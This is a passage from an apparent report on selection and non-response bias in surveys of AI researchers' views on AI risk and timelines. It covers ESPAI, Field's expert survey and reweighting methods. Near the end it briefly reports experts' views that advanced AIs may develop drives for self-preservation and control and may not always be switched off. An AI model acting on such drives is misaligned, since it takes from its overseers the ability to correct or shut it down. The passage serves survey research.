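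Selection can widen the gap in opinion between employers even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 academics and 60 of 100 lab researchers are believers, who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 60%, and the rest are sceptics, who put it at 20%. The average estimate is then 36% in academia and 44% in the labs. If 20 believers move from academia to the labs, the academic average falls to 30% and the lab average rises to about 47%. The gap has doubled from 8 points to nearly 17, while the average across all 200 people is still 40%. Grouping people by employer is therefore a risky way to measure polarisation. A survey of academics alone would show them becoming more sceptical and closer together in their views.

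The four former lab researchers held mixed views about the path to automated research. Doubters may be more likely to leave, or people may grow more doubtful after leaving, but with only four people, the mix of views could also be due to chance.

In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, respondents in industry and academia gave similar answers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in both groups, as was the median on a separate question about extinction. Industry respondents were only slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome against 10% for academics. Grace and colleagues count this similarity as evidence that concern about extinction is robust across the field.

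The two results can both be right. ESPAI's "industry" includes anyone at a company who published at one of the six venues, from frontier labs to firms that use AI for advertising or logistics. On the path to automated research, Field and colleagues' three interviewees from companies outside the frontier were closer to the doubtful academics than to the lab researchers, so averaging the two kinds of company could hide a real difference. The topics also differ, since the interviews found the clearest divide on how fast AI will progress, while the ESPAI medians concern how badly things might turn out. Finally, so many people answer exactly 5% that two groups can share a median even if their most worried members differ a lot.

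The largest gap by employer comes from Anthropic's survey of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), Anthropic polled 1,334 people across every department in August 2026, so the 91% covers much more than the company's researchers. Most of the US adults in the comparison group have no technical background. Academic AI researchers presumably fall between the two groups, but nobody asked them this question.

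Even at its largest, the gap could create only a limited trend. If academics answered exactly like the public, moving 10% of a survey's respondents from academia to Anthropic would raise the overall figure by about 5 points, and the true effect would almost certainly be smaller. The question also concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether it will be safe. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may think alignment is nearly solved or nearly hopeless.

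The Anthropic results bear on why insiders and outsiders differ. Park notes that staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the future. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff. The gap fits the lab interviewees' explanation, first-hand experience, but it fits selection equally well, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic and to work out how to use its products.

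The mix of people who work at AI labs also changes as the companies grow. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and that the company asks applicants whether they would put its mission ahead of its share price. The claim about Amodei comes from one anonymous source and doesn't measure what staff believe. But if early staff joined because they were worried about AI and later staff joined for more ordinary reasons, the average opinion at a lab could shift within a few years of fast hiring.

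### What moved the HLMI forecast by 13 years?

The HLMI forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 in the same round that ESPAI expanded from two venues to six. This is the best available test of whether a change in who is surveyed can create a large trend, because Grace and colleagues have published results by venue.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using answers from 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. For each survey, they averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. They then compared the 2022 and 2023 answers with a test that trims extreme values, and found a difference of about 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues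 first reported the 2022 date as 2059, but minor changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

The wording of the question matters much more. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half did the reverse. In 2023 the first group's forecast was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, a gap larger than the 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023. A change in the balance between the two wordings could have produced most of that trend by accident, but the organisers assigned people to each wording at random in equal numbers. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was closer than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away.

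Grace and colleagues compare NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample, but those authors make up 58% of it, which shrinks any difference between them and the other respondents by more than half. The team's appendix has a better comparison, between these two original venues and the four added ones. The two groups' HLMI forecasts differed by only a quarter of a year. Multiplying each gap between the groups by 42%, the share of respondents from outside the original venues, gives a rough estimate of how much the new venues moved the forecast.

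| Forecast | Date in 2022 | Date in 2023 | Shift | Gap between old and new venues | Shift due to new venues | Gap needed to explain the whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years | 0.25 years | about 0.1 years | 31 years |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years | 6.3 years | about 2.6 years | 114 years |

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have always put it more than sixty years later than HLMI, although the two sound almost the same. The comparison also covers 36 other forecasts, for particular tasks and occupations. Forecasts from the old and new venues differed by less than 0.6 years on 34 of these. The exceptions were skill at Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

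Those figures come without margins of error, and answers about HLMI vary so much that the true gap between venues might be several years, though still far below 31. Even a 5-year gap would account for only about 2 years of the shift, so Grace and colleagues are justified in describing the two groups of participants as similar for this purpose.

The comparison does not show whether the people publishing at NeurIPS and ICML had changed. If authors from old and new venues responded at similar rates, the 2023 list held about 10,700 people from the two original conferences, up from about 8,700 a year earlier, so at least 2,000 of them (19%) were not on the earlier full list. The real proportion must be higher, because many authors do not publish at the same conferences every year. If half were new and the other half still said 2060, the newcomers would have had to say 2034 to produce the entire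 shift.

Nothing in the data suggests a 26-year gap between newcomers' forecasts and everyone else's. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters by time in the field, and again by citations, and found no significant difference in HLMI forecasts either way. Each analysis included only a little over 200 people, too few to find a gap of a few years but probably enough to find one of 26. The test is imperfect because people new to the list are not always new to the field.

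The forecasts for individual tasks hint at what did happen. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, forecasts moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. By the statistical test used for HLMI, seven moved earlier by more than chance would readily explain. Five of those seven tasks involve language or speech, such as writing a bestselling novel or transcribing speech in a noisy room, and none involves playing a game. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so this is roughly the pattern to expect from researchers who had just seen what language models could do. An influx of language-model researchers could produce a similar pattern, but it would have had to happen mostly within the original venues, because the new venues differed so little from them.

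The 13-year figure is still an imprecise measure of how much researchers changed their minds. The forecast for full automation of labour moved more than two decades later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Only 202 people answered that question in 2022, so an unusually cautious group that year could have made the 2023 shift look bigger than it was. The HLMI series comes from more people and shows no such swing. Different kinds of people may also have chosen to respond in 2022 and 2023, and comparing venues cannot rule this out.

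### Reweighting to a fixed mix

When the pool changes in a known way, analysts can correct for it by reweighting. They choose a target mix of groups, then count each person's answer more or less heavily:

weight = group's share in the target ÷ group's share among respondents

For example, if industry researchers make up 40% of the target population but 20% of respondents, each of their answers gets a weight of 2, and every other answer gets a weight of 0.75.

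Analysts can easily use the published figures to hold ESPAI's venue mix fixed, by including only the 2023 respondents who published at NeurIPS or ICML. This changes the HLMI forecast by about a tenth of a year, as the table shows.

Changes in employer are harder to account for. Grace and colleagues publish separate 2023 medians for industry and academia, but an analyst can't use these to calculate an overall median or the spread of answers. That takes individual answers from both rounds, labelled by employer using the same categories. AI Impacts' code is open, and Grace and colleagues have put the data and full questionnaire online. The obstacle is getting the labels, since organisers often remove details such as employer and venue to keep respondents anonymous. AI Impacts could get round this by attaching a coarse label to each answer, such as "frontier lab", "other company" or "university",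 or by running the calculation and publishing the result.

Grace and colleagues' checks suggest that weighting responses by employer would be worthwhile. They compared samples of respondents and non-respondents using public information and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If industry researchers made up 30% of non-respondents, for instance, they would be about 18% of respondents and 28% of everyone invited. Correcting for this would barely change the median risk estimate, because the medians in industry and academia are the same. It might change the tails or the forecasts of explosive growth more, but they give no breakdown by employer for these.

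Giving a small group much more weight makes a survey less precise. Suppose that frontier lab staff were 2% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, or about 56 people, and the target was 20%. Each of their answers would count ten times, so 56 people would determine a fifth of the result. The survey would be about as precise as an unweighted one with 1,050 respondents, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights). A few unusual answers from the 56 could then look like a trend.

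Weighting also can't supply the opinions of people who never received the survey. If frontier labs let only some of their researchers publish, counting each of those researchers ten times can give the labs the right share of the sample, but it still leaves out everyone on confidential work. This helps only if published and unpublished lab researchers think alike, and no survey has tested that. The Anthropic study shows the same limit on a larger scale. Morning Consult, the polling company, drew its US adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted them by age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and income. Park reports that the researchers still warned of differences that demographic weights might not correct. When the company asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month. The public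 may have changed its mind that quickly, or the September panel members may have been keener on AI in some way that the weights did not capture.

Finally, the analyst needs to know how large each group is in the population. A conference can count its authors each year, so weighting by venue is straightforward. For frontier labs, someone would have to find out how many people do AI research there, including those who never publish, and decide which engineers count as researchers. Analysts who decided this differently could weight the same answers to different totals, and if their definitions changed between survey rounds, the reweighting would itself create a composition effect.

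## How far could the people who do not answer change the result?

Reweighting can correct for an employer or a region that is under-represented among respondents, but not for differences of opinion within those groups between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it. Critics of the 2023 ESPAI raised this problem in January 2024 in a forum discussion titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked how large the bias might be in numbers. Nobody can measure the bias directly, but we can work out how strongly opinion would have to affect people's willingness to answer before the published results became misleading.

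### From willingness to answer to an error in the mean

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error. Give each person invited a 1 if they answer and a 0 if they don't. The respondents' average opinion differs from the average of everyone invited by the covariance between these numbers and people's opinions, divided by the response rate f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a list of ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves:

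error in the mean = r × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × SD

Here r is the correlation between answering and opinion, and SD is the standard deviation of opinion among everyone invited. If worried people are more likely to answer, r is positive and the survey overstates worry. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any survey in which people report their real views.

In a survey with a 15% response rate and a standard deviation of 20 points, even a correlation of 0.05 between responding and the risk estimate means that respondents put the risk 2.8 points higher on average than non-respondents. That standard deviation is realistic, since Grace and colleagues report 23 points for the 2023 question on human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. For a yes-or-no question to which 30% of the invited researchers would say yes, the same response rate and correlation mean that about 17.7%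 of those who would say yes respond, compared with 13.8% of the rest.

The table applies the formula to five surveys, with r at 0.05 and the SD at 20 points. It includes the 2024 round of ESPAI because AI Impacts has now released results from it that are newer than the 2023 answers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in its title, and Grace has said that tens of thousands of people did not respond that year. If AI Impacts sent at least 20,000 invitations, the response rate was 8% or less, about half the 2023 rate.

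| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | Error in the mean | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% | 1.9 points | 106 people |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2.4 points | 71 people |
| Field | 111 | about 10% | 3.0 points | 44 people |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 | 8% or less | at least 3.4 points | at most 35 people |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4% | 4.9 points | 17 people |

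The last column gives the size of a random sample, with everyone answering, that would have the same typical error as the survey. The formula is f ÷ ((1 − f) × r²), which does not include the number of people who answered. If AI Impacts had written to ten times as many researchers in 2023 and 15% had answered, the survey would still have been about as accurate as a random sample of 71 people.

A bigger sample shrinks the published margin of error, which makes a biased result more misleading. With 2,778 answers and an SD of 20 points, the usual 95% confidence interval extends only 0.7 points either side of the mean, so an error of 2.4 points would leave the true figure far outside it. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns about the more familiar measure of effective sample size,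 which allows for uneven weights but not for selection bias. A reweighted survey can have an effective sample size of 1,000 by that measure and a far smaller one by Meng's.

By the same formula, a smaller survey can have a smaller error if a larger share of people answer. One critic in the forum discussion proposed writing to a random 4,000 researchers and offering each $100 to respond. The critic put AI Impacts' payments to respondents at about $138,000, which would cover 1,380 answers, a response rate of about 35%. With r still at 0.05, the error would fall from 2.4 points to 1.4, even with half as many respondents. This assumes that $100 would more than double the response rate, which is far from certain.

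### Is a correlation of 0.05 realistic?

Researchers cannot calculate r from survey data alone, because the data include only people who answered. For an election survey, they can compare the answers with the result, which shows how the whole electorate voted. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared a survey of 60,000 American adults with the 2024 presidential result, state by state. Trump voters were less likely to be in the sample, even though the organisers had matched it to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The survey's 4,035 Californians predicted Trump's vote no more accurately than a random sample of 13 would have.

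The correlation r behind that result was only about −0.004. But election polls get answers from fewer than one voter in a thousand, and at such low rates r cannot be much above 0.02 even if only one side answers. ESPAI gets answers from about one in seven of the researchers it invites, so its r can vary much more, and the election figures are a poor guide to it.

The traits that Grace and colleagues could look up for both respondents and non-respondents are more useful. Women answered at about 66% of the overall rate and were roughly a tenth of the researchers invited, which gives a correlation of about −0.05 between answering and being a woman. Industry researchers answered at 61% of the overall rate, so if they are 28% of the list, their correlation is about −0.1. The assumed link between answering and worry is therefore about as strong as the link between answering and being a man. Opinion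 might affect who answers less than these traits do, or more. The response gaps are approximate, because they come from samples of only 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, with a few dozen women in each.

### When does the bias cancel between years?

Like coverage error, non-response bias does not affect a trend if it stays the same size, but it changes whenever the response rate does. If r were 0.05 in every survey and researchers' opinions stayed fixed, moving from the 2023 ESPAI to its 2024 round would add at least 1 point to average worry, and moving to the UCL survey would add 2.5 points. The UCL survey did not find more worry, so differences in its questions, sampling frame or r must have outweighed any such effect.

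The correlation can change too. Among people who voted, Chooi found an r of −0.0030 for Trump supporters in 2024, while Meng's figure for 2016 was −0.0045. The correlation had the same sign in both years but was a third weaker in 2024. Chooi still cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5 by using the 2016 correlations to correct the 2024 survey. Surveys of AI researchers have no election result to compare with, so there is no past measurement of r to correct them with.

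For ESPAI in particular, r may have changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely publicised. Researchers who cared about the risk had a new reason to answer, while those who thought the subject overblown had a new reason not to, and both effects would raise r. On the other hand, the publicity may also have drawn in people who had previously ignored such surveys.

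### What can the answers establish on their own?

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing answers without guessing r at all. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to election polls. They start from the fact that the share of everyone invited who hold a view is an average of the share among respondents and the share among non-respondents, weighted by the size of each group. The survey measures everything in that average except the share among non-respondents, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The true share must therefore lie between:

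lowest value = share among respondents × f

highest value = share among respondents × f + (1 − f)

In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The response rate was 15%, so the share among all the researchers invited could be as low as 5.7% or as high as 90.7%. The range is 85 points wide because 85% of those invited did not answer.

Dominitz and Manski's own example, a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, is worse. It reached 1,532 registered voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. The usual method put Donald Trump at 54.4%, give or take 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the best estimate was 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. Weighting by age, race or schooling does not narrow that range.

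These bounds are too pessimistic to use as forecasts, because reaching them would require all 15,700 or so researchers who did not answer ESPAI to share one opinion, which is implausible. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about those researchers, which Dominitz and Manski's method requires the analyst to state. For example, if the share among non-respondents is within 10 points of the share among respondents, the overall 2023 share lies between 29.5% and 46.5%.

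The same exercise shows how fragile a trend can be. In 2022, about 13% of the researchers invited answered this question, and 48% of those who did gave a 10% chance or more.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Range in 2022 | Range in 2023 | Did the share fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% to 93% | 6% to 91% | Unknown |
| Within 10 points of respondents, either way | 39% to 57% | 30% to 47% | Probably, but the ranges overlap |
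| Less worried than respondents, by up to 10 points | 39% to 48% | 30% to 38% | Yes, by at least 1 point |

So if ESPAI exaggerated worry in both years, but by no more than this amount, worry on this question still fell. The fall is in doubt only if the bias could have been larger or changed direction between the two years.

### AI Impacts' case that the bias is small

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that people's opinions about AI risk had little chance to influence whether they took part. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It linked to earlier surveys, but Grace says the linked pages do not give extinction much prominence. Some people might have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried different logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for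 its work on AI risk. First-round response rates were 8% to 9% whichever logos people saw. Grace calls this an informal test because other parts of the invitation changed too.

Hiding the topic is a sensible precaution because a self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of ESPAI's extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents in 2023. The audience were not AI researchers recruited from conference papers, and the wording and date also differed, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

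About 95% of people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey reached the end, and the average question was answered by 96% of those who saw it. Grace argues that if researchers who dismiss AI risk disliked the subject enough to avoid the survey, more of them should have quit when they reached the extinction questions. Grace also considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the final extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

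That argument is persuasive about people who began answering, but Grace says that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions, around 490 people, left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Most probably left because they were busy. But if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share of answers at 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%.

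Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more eager to answer than others. A handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the other respondents would still have done so.

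The best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the survey's overall median comes from respondents who had thought about the topic only a little or very little. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on it out of concern about smarter-than-human machines, yet their median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for respondents as a whole.

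The measured gaps between demographic groups also seem to have little effect on the main results. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but few of the researchers are women. If their mean estimate of the risk were 5 points lower than men's, their low response rate would raise the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. Researchers who studied in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier and gave a median extinction risk of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would show researchers expecting AI sooner and considering it more dangerous. The effect is probably small. If 40% of the researchers invited studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would bring the HLMI forecast forward by less than a year.

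In the abstract of the journal version, Grace and colleagues summarize this by saying that most groups responded at similar rates. That seems fair for most traits, though not for industry researchers. The similar rates are also evidence only about traits that outsiders can look up. For example, men and women could answer at identical rates even if the worried members of each group answered twice as often as the rest.

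### The people who refuse

Some researchers decline to answer because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of the 2023 questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI would exist, an assumption that not every researcher accepts. Refusals of this kind make r positive.

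Others who share such doubts answer anyway. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, complaining that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because answering meant doing more work for strangers. Mitchell suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the overall rate, which supports the suspicion about junior people. But long-serving researchers were only slightly less worried than newer ones, so having fewer of them can't have changed the results much.

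The same complaint predates ESPAI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In their letter to the most-cited AI authors, they especially asked for responses from people who thought the exercise was misguided. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all previous work in AI.

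Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to answer, which few survey organisers have tried. Three did. Two came from the list of most-cited authors and expected human-level AI earlier than that group's mean and median. The third came from the group who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and gave a date earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

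Three answers can't settle much. More seriously, they came from the most persuadable of the people who had stayed silent. The other 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and anyone with objections as firm as Dreyfus's was presumably among them.

Müller and Bostrom's response rates by group are more informative than their follow-up.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
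|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 6% |

The more worried a group was, the higher its response rate. The mean across all respondents was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited gives about 12%, so uneven response raised the overall figure by about half. If the SD was 20 points, that corresponds to an r of nearly 0.2, four times the value in the earlier table. Müller and Bostrom chose groups with very different outlooks, and had organised or hosted the conferences attended by the two groups with the highest response rates. ESPAI's list is far more uniform, so its r is probably much smaller. The example still shows that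 a survey of AI experts can have a large bias that its overall response rate, 31% in this case, does not reveal.

Field concedes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely than sceptics to respond. To address this, Field reported results separately for academics, industry staff and safety researchers. That deals with differences between the three groups, but the academics' results still leave out sceptical academics who declined to respond.

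For the 2024 ESPAI, Grace added a link that let people say why they were declining. Only 12 out of tens of thousands of people used it. Two gave reasons connected with their views: such research might help campaigns to slow AI down, or might draw attention away from existing problems. Grace suggests that people like this could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely. She says the effect on the results would be small.

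Suppose 10% of non-respondents in 2023 were principled refusers who would all have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled those who answered. The share of all invited researchers giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, so the median would stay at or above 5%. It would drop below 5% if refusers made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. Two refusers among 12 replies is 17%, but with so few replies the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

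### Which results can a minority move?

The claim that a typical AI researcher in 2023 saw some risk is fairly secure. At least 64% of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero. For the true median to be zero, these people would have to have been at least 1.8 times as likely to answer as everyone else. That is roughly the gap in response rates between industry researchers and other researchers, the widest that Grace and colleagues found. Opinion could in principle affect response as much as employer does, but nothing in AI Impacts' evidence suggests so strong an effect. The exact median of 5% is less secure, because the true median would be lower if people who gave 5% or more were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

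Grace's check on people who had thought little about the topic removes the enthusiasts from the sample but cannot add the sceptics who refused to answer. Some of those sceptics, like Dietterich, know the subject well. If they refuse more often than other well-informed people, the respondents who have thought most about AI risk will be more worried than such people are overall. Those respondents did give a higher median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 9% compared with 5%. Grace and colleagues say it is unclear whether thinking about the risk makes people worried or worry makes them think about it, and selective refusal could also contribute to the difference.

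The mean is easier to move than the median. If the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the topic put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 30% on average, everyone else would have to average about 6.6% for the overall mean to be 9%. Leaving out the interested group would then cut the mean by more than a quarter, but could leave the median unchanged. If such people had made up 20% of respondents one year and 10% the next, the mean would fall by more than 2 points even if no one changed their mind.

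A survey can misstate how much experts disagree even when it gets the mean right. Meng's formula applies to the average of any quantity, including squared distance from the true mean, whose average is the variance. In that case, r is the correlation between answering and holding a view far from the mean. If very worried and very dismissive researchers are both more likely to answer than people in the middle, their effects on the mean can cancel out, but the survey will exaggerate disagreement. This would happen if Mitchell's suspicion about people who are keen to be heard is correct. Women's lower response rate would have the same effect, because their expectations are more moderate. Refusals by committed sceptics would instead make disagreement look smaller, by removing one end of the distribution. No ESPAI check measures the net effect.

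The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by 5 points between 2022 and 2023. With an SD of 20 points, non-response alone could have produced this fall only if r had dropped from about 0.1 to zero in little more than a year. The best available test of whether non-response explains a change between rounds is to compare questions. If the 2023 respondents were a less worried group, they should also have given lower answers to the questions that asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts put two of these questions to random subsets of respondents in both years.

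| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | Answers | Mean | SD | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% | 19 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% | 29 |

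Neither the averages nor the spread changed much. The 2022 groups were small, but a 5-point fall on the first question would have been hard to miss. This counts equally against the idea that the 2023 respondents were a much calmer group and the idea that researchers broadly became less worried. The fall on the other question may be due to something about the question itself, such as its format, which required people to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

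Answers could also have stayed stable because two changes cancelled out, such as a real rise in worry and a drop in r. A shift of 0.05 in r between rounds could by itself move the mean on the first extinction question by nearly 3 points in either direction. The two rounds are therefore good evidence against a large swing in researchers' views of extinction risk between 2022 and 2023, but they could not have detected a small one.

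## Do worried researchers select themselves into the field and its polls?

People's opinions about AI can affect who is available to survey long before anyone sends an invitation. In career selection, opinions affect who enters the field. Someone who fears advanced AI may take up safety research because of that fear, or may refuse to work on AI at all. In response selection, which causes non-response bias, opinions affect who answers. In exit selection, they affect who leaves an employer or the field. Each kind of selection can raise or lower the level of concern that surveys measure.

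| Selection | Raises measured concern if | Lowers measured concern if |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Worried people become safety researchers and publish where organisers look for names | Worried people refuse to help build AI and never join the field |
| Response | Worried people answer because the subject matters to them | Worried company staff keep quiet to protect their jobs |
| Exit | Safety researchers who stop worrying move to other work | Worried staff resign |

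The three effects multiply. If we count the number of worried people for every unworried one:

ratio among respondents = ratio at the start × relative entry rate × relative staying rate × relative response rate

Suppose 20% of the students who could go into AI research are worried about AI risk. Suppose also that, compared with everyone else, worried people are half as likely to enter the field, 90% as likely to stay and 1.5 times as likely to answer a survey. About 10% of the field would then be worried, but 14% of respondents would be. Correcting for response rates would bring the estimate back to 10%, but it would still miss the views of people who found the evidence so alarming that they stayed out of the field.

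### Do people who expect disaster avoid building AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that the leading labs are run by the kind of people who could convince themselves that building superintelligence would be okay. They write that some people in 2015 already worried that alignment might be difficult, but "none of them founded OpenAI".

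If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that expecting disaster keeps people out of the field, a survey of people who build AI understates how alarming the evidence looks to everyone who has examined it. But expecting a serious risk of disaster does not keep everyone out. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote lab leaders who sound very worried. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, well above the 5% that the median ESPAI respondent gave for an extremely bad outcome.

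Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some of these leaders probably don't deeply believe what they say. They may be right, but this makes the argument hard to test with surveys, which only record what people say. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people who think disaster is nearly certain rarely take jobs that would bring it closer, while people who put the risk at 10% or 20% often do, perhaps because they hope to make the technology safer. Career selection would then mostly remove the highest estimates, which would lower the mean and the standard deviation but might hardly move the median.

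Avoidance could also produce a misleading trend. In the example above, suppose new evidence raises the worried share of students from 20% to 30%, but also makes worried students only a quarter as likely as others to enter the field. Once enough new students had replaced older researchers, surveys would show the worried share of the field falling from about 10% to 9%, because the more alarming evidence had kept more of the worried students out.

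Expectations about the speed of progress may have the opposite effect. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, especially work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems with broadly human-level abilities. In an older collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, though AI Impacts warns that greater expertise could also explain this gap. People who expect human-level AI soon are often more worried about it, so this selection could bring worried people into the field while avoidance keeps other worried people out. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

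Career selection is easier to see in narrow fields. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind to surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but that is poor evidence about philosophers in general, because believers are more likely to choose the subject. Career selection can also change the comparison group. A professional forecaster who concludes that AI is very dangerous may retrain as a safety researcher, which leaves the remaining forecasters less worried on average. Part of the gap between superforecasters and existential risk experts could have arisen this way, even if both groups started with the same mix of views.

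### Does knowledge produce concern, or concern knowledge?

Safety researchers know the arguments for concern better than most of their colleagues. Knowing the arguments may have made them worried, or they may have learned the arguments because they were already worried. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured how well 111 experts knew the arguments and how worried they were. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were safety researchers and 8% did something else. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey.

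Field asked participants how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little.

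The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with these ideas. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. But participants did not need to know the vocabulary to be concerned. About 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most did not know the term for the idea behind this.

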